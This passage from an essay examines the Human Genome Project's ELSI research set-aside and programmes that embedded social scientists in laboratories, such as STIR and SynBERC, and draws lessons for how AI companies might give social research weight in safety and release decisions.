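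However, the answer may make no difference to what the company does. A review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) criticized Collins and Evans for treating expertise as an individual's ability and paying little attention to the institutions that decide whose expertise counts. The AIDS activists, for example, might have failed an imitation game, but they changed drug trials, and Collins and colleagues accept that this took political activism as well as knowledge. Collins passed the game but didn't change anything at LIGO, nor did he want to. A social scientist who scores 0.75 can likewise spend years on a safety team without changing any release decisions.

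## Funding social research as a separate programme: the Human Genome Project

An organisation can also leave its technical teams unchanged and fund social research separately. The best-known example began with the Human Genome Project, the international effort from 1990 to 2003 to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Its American funders set aside a fixed share of the research budget to study the project's effects on people. That money funds the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) programme, which is still running.

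### How the programme worked

In October 1988 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, spoke to reporters as the new head of the genome project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. In reply to a question, he promised 3 to 5 per cent of the budget for studies of the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Eric Juengst, a bioethicist who ran the ELSI programme at NIH from 1990 to 1994, recalls in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that the members of Congress who funded NIH were as surprised as the scientists.

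Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024), in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'*, suggest that the promise had earlier origins. The bioethicist Thomas Murray had urged Congress to support such work at a 1988 hearing that Watson attended. The 1970s dispute over splicing genes between species had also left Watson worried that public fear would lead to needless regulation.

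Some of Watson's colleagues thought the money was wasted. In 1990 a senior NIH official asked why anyone would subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, added 3 per cent of its genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989.

Most of the money went out as grants. NIH listed nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, and past misuses of genetics. Academics sent in proposals, a panel of specialists scored each proposal, and the genome project's advisory council then reviewed it. Grant recipients worked at their own universities and drew their own conclusions.

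ELSI also had a working group of seven people, chaired by Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist who studied Huntington's disease. At first the group mainly planned research. In 1990 Representative David Obey pressed Watson for practical results, and the group began to draft policy as well. Hanna (1995), a policy consultant, noted that the group's position was weak because the director of NIH's genome centre could dismiss six of its seven members at will. Federal rules treated working groups as temporary, so those six were technically consultants.

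In 1993 Congress wrote the set-aside into law, requiring the genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on proposals about "the ethical and legal issues associated with the genome project" (quoted in Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). The clause doesn't mention social issues, so it didn't require that any of the money go to social scientists.

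### What 5 per cent came to

NIH's ELSI programme had $1.57 million in fiscal 1990. By 2021 it had about $23 million, according to Dolan and colleagues. The genome centre had by then become the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

| Fiscal year | NHGRI's budget for outside research | ELSI's budget | ELSI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $391 million | $21 million | 5.37% |
| 2019 | $405 million | $21 million | 5.19% |
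| 2020 | $430 million | $22 million | 5.12% |
| 2021 | $437 million | $23 million | 5.26% |

The law set a minimum of 5 per cent, and the share has stayed close to that, although Watson suggested in the early 1990s that it could reach 10 per cent by 1996. The percentage applies only to the money NHGRI gives to outside researchers, so spending on the institute's own laboratories doesn't increase the set-aside.

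These sums were small compared with the cost of the science. According to Juengst, ELSI had paid out a little over $10 million by 1993, about as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received in that year alone.

NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) breaks down the programme's $23.53 million for fiscal 2023. Of this, 60 per cent went to research that academics had proposed themselves, 22 per cent to work that NHGRI had requested, such as research centres, and 11 per cent to training. Only 3 per cent, about $0.7 million, went to ELSI research embedded in genome projects.

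NIH's grant process also affected who got the money. NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000) found too few lead researchers from economics, anthropology and moral philosophy. The review panel suspected that the cause was the standard application, which was long and suited clinical studies and surveys better than legal or historical analysis. A company that asks social scientists to apply for funds on a form designed for engineers could get a similar result.

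### The conflict of 1996

Watson resigned in 1992 amid a dispute over whether NIH should patent genes, and Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist, took over the genome centre the next year. Critics were attacking ELSI for producing conferences and academic papers but little policy. A House committee had complained in 1992 that nobody had a process for turning ELSI's research into recommendations to Congress.

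Francis Collins agreed that ELSI should produce more policy, and began by strengthening the working group. He paid for two professional staff out of the budget for his own new laboratories, and the group gained clinicians, members of the public and genome scientists.

In 1994 *The Bell Curve*, a book that claimed there were racial differences in IQ, set off a public argument about genes and race. The working group wanted to publish a statement on the book's errors and to fund research on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes affect behaviour. According to Karabin and colleagues, Collins and his staff argued that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behaviour, and they delayed the statement.

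In early 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, a law professor who had succeeded Wexler as chair, resigned in protest that February. She accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public statements, and Collins of adding a genome scientist as a voting member without asking the group. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion, but said that because the group was not a free-standing commission, there had to be "some limits to its autonomy".

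Troy Duster, a sociologist, took over the group temporarily and asked for it to become independent of the centre. He thought it absurd to spend 95 per cent on mapping genes and 5 per cent on the consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?"

On 30 April Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, appointed an outside committee to evaluate the arrangement. In December the *Report of the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* described the working group's task as "so broad and complex as to be confusing". The committee had heard serious concerns that the group lacked independence and resources, and that the centre's staff failed to share essential information. It proposed dividing the group's work, with a small committee overseeing the grants, NIH coordinating ethics work across its institutes, and a new committee in the office of the health secretary developing policy on genetics.

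The remaining members of the working group resigned in expectation of the new arrangement, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

### A curb on independence or a better home for policy?

Collins may have used the evaluation to get rid of a group he couldn't control. He appointed the evaluators about two months after Andrews resigned. His centre had opened its own policy office in 1995, so the working group was a competitor. The panels that replaced it at the centre reviewed grants and suggested priorities, but did not draft national policy. Karabin and colleagues interviewed someone who believed that the centre's leaders wanted to control the legislative agenda and "basically managed to kill the working group".

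The evaluation may instead have moved policymaking to people with more authority. In 1998 the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing, and a successor with a wider remit worked until 2011. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning. Both helped to direct ELSI, starting in the 1990s, so they know the programme well and have a reason to defend it.

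Dolan and colleagues give both readings of Collins's motive and leave readers to decide between them. "Routine" seems too mild, given the timing. But evaluators chosen to bury the working group would hardly have criticised the centre's own staff, and the higher-level committee did useful work, notably on gene patents. The evidence about motive is also weaker than it looks, because the two critical histories aren't independent of each other. Sandra Soo-Jin Lee and Mildred Cho co-wrote both, and much of what both report about the quarrel comes from Andrews.

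Moving policy higher up also exposed it to political pressure. When the Bush administration relaunched the health secretary's committee, Brickley reported in *The Scientist* that critics objected to the conservative views of some appointees. Dolan and colleagues think few of the bodies that inherited the policy work were truly independent of NIH's priorities either.

Behavioural genetics, the subject that caused the quarrel, eventually received some funding. The 2000 review still listed it among the issues needing more attention. By 2005, according to a report by ELSI's advisers held on ELSIhub, the field's online resource centre, the programme had funded a small number of projects on it, including one at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Academics were therefore able to study the topic, but about a decade after the working group had wanted to speak about it.

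### Effects on research practice

ELSI's best-documented effect was on the rules for research on people. Geneticists looking for the genes behind a disease often study large families, which raises problems that federal rules in 1990 didn't cover. For example, a researcher might ask one patient to recruit a cousin, or publish a family tree that neighbours could recognise. Scientists and patients raised these problems at an ELSI conference in 1991, and a second meeting in 1992 showed that research groups were interpreting the same rules in contradictory ways.

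NIH then brought geneticists, ethicists and ELSI grantees together to write guidance, which became a new chapter in the handbook the government sends to every research ethics board in the country. Some universities adopted stricter rules of their own when they heard the chapter was coming. An alliance of patient groups turned the guidance into a brochure for about 200 member organisations. These steps are documented, and the guidance did not exist before. Juengst adds that the subject wasn't on the working group's list of priorities, or even among the topics NIH had invited proposals on.

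Researchers also used to assume that they could reuse stored blood and tissue samples without asking the donors, as long as no names were attached. In 1994 ELSI and the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, held a meeting where participants argued fiercely about this. The resulting recommendations, published in 1995, called for researchers to obtain new consent or a formal waiver. Many scientists objected that this would cost time and money.

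Boyer and McEwen say the recommendations became the basis for many of today's consent procedures and influenced NIH's 2014 policy on sharing genetic data. Researchers changed their practice after first opposing the change, which is good evidence of influence. However, Boyer and McEwen think it also mattered a great deal that identifying people from supposedly anonymous DNA became much easier.

Medical guidelines are a more disputed case. In 1991 ELSI paid for studies of how to offer people a test for the cystic fibrosis gene, which healthy parents can pass on to their children. Hanna thought the studies would come too late to matter, since by early 1993 the test was cheaper and more accurate and the debate had died down. Hanna was right that the studies were slow, but wrote before the results were in. In 1997 an NIH conference based its recommendations on those results, and two professional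 bodies then used the recommendations in guidelines for doctors.

### Effects on law

ELSI's clearest legal effect, which its admirers seldom mention, was on protection against genetic discrimination at work. In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, to protect people with risky genes under the new Americans with Disabilities Act. The commission refused because a genetic risk isn't an existing disability, and its regulations included none of the group's recommendations. Juengst describes three years of argument among the commission, ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department. By April 1995 the commission had agreed that the act covered genetic tests before employment. Its original position is on record, so it clearly changed its mind, but the grantees were not the only ones pressing it.

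There is moderately good documentation connecting ELSI research to the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on genes linked to breast cancer. Researchers at an ELSI-funded centre at Duke University worked on gene patents. ELSI research informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee, which became part of the evidence in the case. The Court ruled that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene. Nobody knows whether the justices would have ruled differently without the report.

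The link to the 1996 Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act is weaker. An ELSI task force with members from insurers, consumer groups and state governments concluded that the only secure protection was to stop insurers from judging individual risk at all. Wexler briefed Hillary Clinton on the report at an awards dinner, and its recommendations went into the Clinton administration's health reform bill, which failed. The 1996 act stopped insurers from treating genetic risk alone as a pre-existing condition. Dolan and colleagues show how the task force's ideas reached the failed bill, but not how they got from there to the act.

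The hardest claim to test is that ELSI research influenced the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic grounds. NHGRI says ELSI scholars "contributed momentum" to the law, and they had studied genetic discrimination since 1990. But nearly every state had already passed its own law on genetic privacy or discrimination, and Collins had been urging Congress to pass a national one. Many people wanted the law, so ELSI research may have added little except better arguments.

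### Effects on the genome science itself

ELSI had a smaller effect on which science the genome project did. By 1995 most of the material for the first human sequence came from one anonymous person. The scientists didn't see this as a serious problem, but ELSI researchers and others objected that someone might identify the donor, which could expose both the donor and their relatives to discrimination, and that one person's DNA was a poor symbol of all humanity. The project's staff and scientists worked out a way to recruit more donors with proper consent. Boyer and McEwen admit that the change may have slowed the project. They don't say how much of the finished sequence came from the new donors.

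The programme had more influence on the HapMap Project, which mapped genetic differences among populations after the first sequence was complete. ELSI had already paid anthropologists, sociologists and historians to study the risks of comparing groups. When the project began in the early 2000s, these researchers advised on which populations to include and how to name them, and insisted that the project consult each community before taking samples. The consultations were slow and frustrated some of the geneticists.

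ELSI may also have helped delay the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to collect DNA from about 500 isolated indigenous populations. In 1993 William Schneider, a historian with an ELSI grant, correctly predicted that the plan would anger people in poorer countries. NIH and the Department of Energy declined to support it until its organisers had better relations with the people they wanted to study. Juengst counts this as a case of ethics slowing science. The anger itself probably did more to stop the funding than Schneider's prediction did.

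ELSI never took up the question of whether the genome project deserved its funding. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, called this perhaps the most important issue, but a planning workshop gave it no priority. When someone at the workshop asked whether the project would distort research in molecular biology, Lander replied that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics".

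Later studies narrowed the questions further. From 2000 to 2006, a $30 million study tested whether doctors should screen the public for a gene that can cause hereditary haemochromatosis, a build-up of iron in the body. NIH made ELSI research part of the study from the start, but fixed the questions, survey method and timing in advance. The findings helped to persuade experts not to recommend general screening. But Karabin and colleagues point out that the social researchers could not ask whether the study should go ahead or on what terms. Frustration with arrangements like these helped prompt attempts to give social scientists more say by placing them inside laboratories.

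### "Missed opportunity" or "un-commission"

Hanna called ELSI a possible "missed opportunity" because it had no reliable way to get its research to policymakers. Researchers published in academic journals that few officials read, and one grantee's plan relied on "a general audience of intelligent readers". Grants also let people who knew how to write proposals set the agenda. The first set of grants, nearly $900,000, went to eight white men in academic and policy jobs. Hanna thought a more varied working group might have paid attention to commercial interests and patents, which the group had assumed others at the genome centre were handling. The patent dispute then contributed to Watson's resignation.

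Other critics said Watson agreed to the set-aside to get the genome project past Congress. Juengst, describing other people's suspicions to Hanna, used the phrase "unavoidable political tax". Andrews made a harsher claim, that Watson had told a policy meeting he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". This account is second-hand, and Andrews had left the group after a bitter quarrel with Watson's successor. It is also hard to reconcile with Watson's actions. He put Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist sceptical of the genome project, in the working group, and pushed the group to be more active. A few people who had worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he believed in ELSI. He may have had both motives, and the programme's effects don't depend on which was stronger.

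Juengst accepted that ELSI had no authority over policy but thought its critics were wrong to want a commission, which works for a few years on a fixed list of subjects and depends on politicians. He saw ELSI as an "un-commission", a lasting network of scholars who could follow a problem wherever it led and help whoever needed them. His best example was the new rules for family studies, which nobody had planned. In an essay published the same year the working group fell apart, he wrote that he feared the group would ruin this flexibility by trying to behave like a commission.

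The grant system did protect researchers who were critical of genetics. A geneticist at one review meeting said that ELSI was the only federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it". But Juengst's own account shows that the protection had limits. NIH once cancelled a grant for a conference on genetics and crime that reviewers had approved, and reinstated it only after a national controversy. Under Collins, staff also had to defend historical and philosophical studies for longer and longer after reviewers had approved them.

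Juengst was right about how a field grows, and the employment commission's change of mind supports the claim that scholars could affect policy without a formal channel. Hanna was right about speed and reliability, because ELSI's successes usually took years and depended on somebody in power being willing to listen. Congress had already created a stronger arrangement in 1974, when the law establishing America's first national bioethics commission required the health secretary either to carry out its recommendations or to explain why not. Congress could have given the working group a similar right to an answer but did not.

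The delay is a more serious problem for an AI company than it was for geneticists. Six years passed between the call for cystic fibrosis studies and the conference that used them. An AI company would probably replace its model several times in that time, so such a grant could inform its general rules but not any particular product launch.

### The programme in 2026

ELSI has outlasted the project that created it. In September 2025 its advisers discussed a review of all its investments over 35 years, covering more than 600 projects. According to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), staff examined the topics, populations and research methods, and the advisers asked about gaps and how funding had varied over time and between regions. Such a review can describe what ELSI has studied but not which decisions it changed. The 2000 review criticised the lack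 of proper tracking of what grants produced after they ended, which has made the programme's influence hard to measure.

In the most recent firm figures, NHGRI put the set-aside at $23.53 million for fiscal 2023 and listed eight staff in 2024: a division director, four programme directors, two analysts and a programme specialist. Its May 2026 report gives neither a newer budget nor a new head count. According to the report, NHGRI has lost its communications office staff, can't update its website and doesn't know whether it will keep one. The advisers, who normally meet every three months, had met twice since the previous annual report. They asked whether NIH would appoint new members to the institute's council, and urged NHGRI to tell researchers that it still valued ELSI work and had money for it.

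The grants themselves look fairly safe for now. In May 2026 the institute's staff proposed renewing the main scheme with only minor changes (NHGRI, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)*, 2026). Small projects would run for one to three years and larger ones for up to five.

### What a budget share guarantees

The 1996 conflict best shows what the set-aside protected. Collins could veto a book and see his advisers replaced, but he couldn't spend ELSI's money on sequencing, because Congress had reserved it. An AI company's promise of a fixed share of funding would be weaker, since the managers who made it could withdraw it. A company could make the promise harder to break by signing multi-year contracts or giving the money to an outside body, as some company grant funds do.

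Steady funding also trains researchers. Dolan and colleagues say that before ELSI, policymakers could draw on almost no literature about the social effects of a new technology. In 2020 the programme spent 18 per cent of its budget on training. When the HapMap scientists needed advice on how to approach communities, some researchers had already studied the question. This supply of researchers is the strongest argument for a set-aside. A company that looks for experts on dependence only after its chatbot runs into problems will find few who have studied chatbots.

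A percentage target needs a defined total. If an AI company spends $1 billion a year on research, including $800 million on computing, 5 per cent of the whole is $50 million, but 5 per cent of what remains after computing is $10 million. The company also has to define what counts as social research, or managers may meet the target by relabelling engineers' work on content filters. The 1993 law left room for this kind of ambiguity because it named only ethical and legal issues.

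Reserving part of a budget for social research also doesn't give the researchers a say in decisions. ELSI's researchers could study almost anything about genetics except whether the genome project was worth its cost, and they changed the project's plans mainly when its scientists were willing to listen. A safety organisation that reserves money in the same way should name, for each study it funds, a manager who must read the results and reply by a set date.

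## Placing social scientists inside the laboratory

ELSI's grants gave social researchers little say in what geneticists did from day to day. When nanotechnology began to attract large public budgets, American lawmakers wanted closer contact between social researchers and scientists. A 2003 act called for research on ethics and social effects to become part of the technical work "insofar as possible". Several groups responded by embedding social researchers in laboratories.

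### Four questions about a decision

Erik Fisher, a humanities scholar, spent 33 months in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, where he devised a way of questioning researchers that fits on a sheet of paper divided into quarters. Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist whom Fisher trained to use the sheet, explains the four parts in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015).

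- The opportunity is a situation in which the researcher has to decide something.
- The considerations are whatever bears on the decision, such as cost, safety or a supervisor's wishes.
- The alternatives are the courses of action open to the researcher.
- The outcome is what the researcher does.

The embedded researcher and the scientist fill in the sheet together and return to it as the work goes on. Fisher thought repeated questions would bring out options and worries that scientists had never put into words. The scientist can ignore anything that comes up.

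The table sets an early case from Fisher (2008), in *Laboratory Engagements*, beside an invented one from an AI company.

| Part | A student growing carbon nanotubes | A team testing a chatbot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Can the tubes grow inside a thin quartz fibre? | Does the chatbot respond safely to users who mention suicide? |
| Considerations | The usual catalyst, ferrocene, is messy, and the fibre's size is a problem | Engineers wrote all the test messages, and launch is three weeks away |
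| Alternatives | At first only ferrocene, later "maybe ferrofluid" | Ask crisis-line counsellors to write half the messages |
| Outcome | Ferrocene failed and ferrofluid worked | The engineer decides, and the sheet records the reason |

The student was working on an engineering doctorate, and the laboratory director's design specified only ferrocene. After some weeks of conversation, the student tried ferrofluid, a liquid full of tiny magnetic particles, which became the catalyst in the finished dissertation. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*, describe what seems to be the same swap and add that it raised the yield and fouled the instruments less. The student also changed how the laboratory disposed of waste from the experiment and drew up safety rules.

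This passes the test of influence, because the original plan was on record and the student had been unable to think of an alternative. But only one of the three students Fisher worked closely with changed any practice. Early objections included "it's not our job" and "others will decide".

### Thirty laboratories

With money from the National Science Foundation, Fisher then had other researchers, mostly doctoral students, repeat the exercise. The project, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), grew to 30 studies in 13 countries, each meant to last 12 weeks. According to Fisher's final report, reproduced on the grants website Grantome, scientists came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies and adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research in 66%. One laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process.

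The embedded researchers could choose how far to rely on Fisher's sheet, and the report gives results by how much they used it. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

| Use of the sheet to structure conversations | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The pattern doesn't prove that the sheet caused the changes. A friendly laboratory makes it easy to use the sheet every week, and may also be more willing to change. The sheet also makes changes easier to notice, since it records what the scientist was planning. Fisher could have tested this directly by choosing at random who used the sheet. The 30 studies are fair evidence that regular questions can lead to changes at the bench, but they don't reliably show how often this would happen in a laboratory that had not agreed to take part.

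### What changed at the bench

Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, ran two of the STIR studies, in Delft and Arizona. He followed four doctoral students in molecular biology for 8 to 12 hours a week, and interviewed four others only at the start and the end (Schuurbiers 2011, *What happens in the Lab*). The students he followed found his questions useful for their own purposes. One spotted a calculation error while looking back over the work to explain it. Another saw from a diagram of the project how many lines of research were running at once, and concluded that some had to be dropped.

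Schuurbiers also noticed that people who wore double gloves to keep a harmful chemical off their skin would open cupboards with the outer glove still on. He mentioned it at a laboratory meeting, which set off a heated debate, and a few days later some members were wearing their lab coats again, which the safety rules had not achieved. The article doesn't compare how the two groups' answers changed over the 12 weeks, so the four extra students add less to the study than they might have.

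It was unclear whether the method would work in a company, where managers care about time and secrecy. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tried it at Royal DSM, a Dutch firm with more than 22,000 employees. Steven Flipse held ten weekly interviews with each of five researchers, plus one before and one after. All five were working on a microbe that would make a product otherwise derived from petroleum. He added an economic perspective to the sheet, since Fisher's version covered only technical and social ones.

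The project's lead geneticist had wanted to present results at a conference, but the business department refused. Flipse and the geneticist discussed why. Within about three months the geneticist had permission to speak and was arguing that a talk would show the market a greener process. Flipse had also raised the matter with the executives, so the new argument may not have been the reason for the change. Four of the five researchers had expected the interviews to be an addition to their jobs, but by the end all five saw them as part of the work. Managers agreed that individuals had benefited but had hoped for a clearer gain to the whole company.

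Shannon Conley, a political scientist, had a harder start in a Vancouver laboratory that studied prenatal diagnosis and infertility. According to Gorman and colleagues, members feared that she had come to look for wrongdoing and would tell them how to be more ethical. She couldn't follow their jargon, and searching online didn't help. When they urged her to learn the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard method of copying a stretch of DNA, she agreed. The postdoctoral researcher who taught her thought one of her results was good enough to photograph as a model for others. Members began leaving articles on her desk, and the laboratory added her name and picture to the list on its door.

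That trust gave Conley's questions some influence. Members had been taking and analysing each other's blood for their research under unwritten understandings, and after she asked about this they drew up explicit rules. At a meeting she led near the end of her three months, she passed on a student's wish to keep patients informed. The director thought workshops unsuitable because the samples included placentas from failed and aborted pregnancies, but later told everyone to write a plain account of their research for a patients' newsletter.

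The new blood rules and the newsletter did more than make the laboratory more efficient, but neither changed what it studied. For a safety team, the easy lesson is that hands-on work wins trust, so a newly embedded sociologist should start with it. Gorman and colleagues also describe a philosophy student, Antonio Calleja-López, who learned to make gold microscope tips for a solar-cell laboratory. The team didn't need his tips, and he thought the main result of making them was that the group accepted him.

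### SynBERC and the quarrel over biosecurity

The social scientists at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) wanted to change more than procedures. SynBERC, founded in 2006, was a group of university laboratories led by Berkeley. The National Science Foundation gave it about $23.3 million and required it to include research on ethics, security and social questions. Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, led that work under the name "human practices".

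Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett thought the older bioethics was too narrow for the new biology. *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* traces it to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. The remedy was to protect research subjects through informed consent, but many people thought genomics threatened human nature itself. Rabinow's slide presentation *Human Practices* gives the programme's metric as "flourishing". By the programme's demanding standard for working together, a collaboration is worthwhile if biologists and anthropologists can together name a problem that neither would have named alone. Stavrianakis, then one of Rabinow's students, later used this standard to judge STIR.

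By 2010 the arrangement was failing. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011) reproduces a New York Times article by Jennifer Gollan that quotes both sides. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified food, but it did not do the reporting.

Rabinow said he had used memos, papers and private conversations to give the centre's director, Jay Keasling, practical methods for improving security and preparing for disasters, and that the centre largely ignored them. He feared that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences from companies and assemble a deadly virus. Keasling called the idea of a terrorist doing this "kind of far-fetched", and SynBERC said it used the same materials biologists had used since the 1970s.

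Keasling complained that Rabinow had failed to do the job. According to Kevin Costa, the administrative director, Rabinow never produced a handbook that scientists or companies could understand. Companies in the project had also asked for advice on what to tell the public in a disaster, and Costa said they never received it. Rabinow replied that his work wasn't hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

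In March 2010 the National Science Foundation criticised parts of the security research as "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental" and called for new leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer who was already SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left.

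The foundation was a third party, so its criticism gives Keasling's side some support, but Costa's account also helps Rabinow. Costa said the scientists looked to Rabinow to lead while he waited for them to show more enthusiasm, and that nobody, Keasling included, had taken the lead on the projects. If so, no one had to act on Rabinow's recommendations or explain why they hadn't. His chosen metric, flourishing, didn't help him, since it is hard to show a funder that it has increased.

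Rabinow and Bennett (2012) give an insider's account in *Designing Human Practices*. *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, the Center for Genetics and Society's review of the book, reports that biologists met the pair's concerns with dismissal, lack of interest and at times hostility. The review calls Rabinow's removal largely unexplained, although the Times had already reported the foundation's recommendation.

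Biosecurity stayed on the centre's agenda. EBRC, its successor organisation, describes in *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)* a "Policy & Practices" group that worked on biosafety and biosecurity, environmental regulation, ownership, and training leaders for the field. The scientist-led centre was evidently willing to work on security in a form it could use, but it was less tolerant of an anthropologist who thought its scientists "profoundly irresponsible".

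### Observing without disturbing

A social scientist can also keep the job but find no room in it for criticism. "Caring for nanotechnology? Being an integrated social scientist" (2015) describes Ana Viseu's three years as the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility, a shared nanotechnology laboratory. In Viseu's account, social scientists were expected to observe but not disturb. They became the people who cared about society on the laboratory's behalf, and others often did not see the personal and intellectual burden this placed on them.

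British synthetic biologists also had fixed ideas about what social scientists were for. In another 2015 article, Andrew Balmer, Jane Calvert and other social scientists who had worked with them described being treated as representatives of the public, as people who could foretell the future, as critics, and even as the "wife" in the partnership. Being seen as a representative of the public may explain why Calvert kept meeting people who expected public outreach.

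Formal standing can improve the role that social scientists are offered. Conley had to earn her place by learning PCR, but when Balmer and Kate Bulpin joined the University of Sheffield's student team, a sociologist was already a co-investigator on the grant and had worked with several of the scientific advisers for years. Balmer and Bulpin say that the advisers' side of the project treated Balmer as an equal, and that this helped persuade the students to put time into the social questions.

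### Why the direction of a project is harder to change

The scientists readily made small improvements because they already wanted them. A cleaner catalyst or a conference talk benefits the person who has to make the change, whereas questioning the project's purpose threatens a grant, a thesis or, in a company, a launch.

Stavrianakis saw how easily a project's purpose could change without any discussion of whether it should. He did his STIR study in a biotechnology laboratory in Basel, where he filled in sheets with scientists more than a hundred times. One of them, Giovanni, was working on a cheap way to make a type of antibiotic against drug-resistant bacteria. Few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics. When asked about alternatives, Giovanni suggested bringing in cosmetics companies, because the drug also worked against acne. The sheet listed this as one more option.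 Giovanni showed no unease about the shift from saving lives to treating acne. A local pharmaceutical company soon hired him.

Stavrianakis concluded that the sheet helped scientists describe and manage their situation by their own standards, but gave the anthropologist no way to raise a different kind of problem. Fisher also had doubts. At a workshop in 2010, Schuurbiers reported that a student choosing between a human gene and a mouse gene had picked the mouse gene partly for ethical reasons. Fisher asked, "Did this stick with someone? Did it get taken up later?" Schuurbiers had only hunches. Fisher wondered aloud whether the tragedy of the whole enterprise was "that we're simply doing the modern project better".

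The people the social scientists worked beside also had little power over the direction of research. Schuurbiers discussed with his doctoral students whether society should have a say in what science gets funded. The students argued that nobody can predict which research will be useful, so funders should leave scientists free, although private companies paid for much of their own work. When he pressed them, they saw the contradiction and found the subject interesting. But doctoral students can't choose their laboratory's sponsors. At DSM, the business department decided whether the geneticist could speak. An AI company that places a psychologist among the engineers who write tests should expect the psychologist to improve the tests but not to affect which products it builds.

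Michael Gorman, a psychologist, did influence a project's direction, under unusually good conditions. He and a materials scientist, James Groves, supervised a master's student in nanotechnology as equals, and started by asking which global problems the student's work might help with. Heart disease became the long-term goal, and the thesis was a modest step toward it, a search for materials that could hold a blood cell in place while researchers studied how it deforms. The team made a small discovery about depositing two metal oxides on a surface and filed a patent application. Groves told Gorman that he would have given up on such a hard problem without the social goal.

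Gorman had formal authority, and the project had no plan yet for him to disrupt. Groves was also keen, and the idea of starting from global problems was his. This case is a single master's thesis, described by one of its supervisors. It still fits the other cases, since the social scientist who most affected the direction of the work was the one who joined before anyone had chosen that direction.

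Pressure from outside the laboratory may change research more than social scientists working inside it. In a commentary on Schuurbiers's work, the sociologist Wynne writes that research on genetically modified plants changed direction mostly because of public controversy between about 1996 and 2004, when protesters destroyed field trials. Social scientists took part in that debate, but mainly as interpreters of the public.

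### Whether embedded researchers keep their distance

Anthropologists have long warned against "going native", or joining a group so fully that one can no longer see it from outside. Conley did this on purpose, but Gorman and colleagues, who include Conley, say she knew each time she put on the lab coat that she would take it off at the end of the day. They admit the risk that someone could become unable to take it off.

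The evidence suggests that embedded researchers keep their critical opinions but hold many of them back. Schuurbiers writes that an embedded scholar is a guest with no "jurisdiction" in a serious moral disagreement, and that "critical views cannot be allowed to disrupt good relationships". Flipse and colleagues say something similar about industry, where criticism has to stay "research tolerable" and too much could damage relations with managers as well as researchers. Stavrianakis was free to criticise STIR in a journal years after leaving Basel, whereas Rabinow kept his distance while still inside SynBERC and lost the leadership of his programme.

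These people held back even though their hosts did not pay them and they stayed for only about three months. American public money funded Conley and Stavrianakis, and Dutch research bodies funded Flipse's project. Calvert, who worked with synthetic biologists for much longer, began to feel loyalty to them. A psychologist on an AI company's payroll, with shares in it and friends on the team, will probably find it harder still to disagree. Nobody has measured this, but a company could reduce the risk by moving embedded researchers to a new team every year or so, before they have too much to lose by disagreeing. With each move, they would lose some of the fluency and trust that made them useful.

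Nearly everything known about these placements, whether favorable or pessimistic, comes from the embedded researchers. Fisher needed STIR to work, and Rabinow had a reputation to defend. The two most critical accounts aren't independent either, since Stavrianakis was Rabinow's student and resigned from SynBERC with him. The hosts appear mostly in quotations that the visitors chose. The Times article on SynBERC is an exception, and in it the two sides disagreed about almost everything.

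Gorman and colleagues accept that their claims for embedding still need testing, and they suggest a method that a company could adopt cheaply. The embedded researcher and a member of the host team separately describe the same episode, and someone compares the two accounts with notes made at the time. This would guard against the flattering memories that distort a decision log written after the event.

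## Giving social findings force in release decisions

The social scientists who worked inside laboratories improved procedures but seldom affected which projects went ahead. An AI company makes that larger kind of choice when it decides whether to release a new model or a change to an existing one. A psychologist's findings about a chatbot's effect on people then have to compete with a launch date and with measurements that are easier to present.

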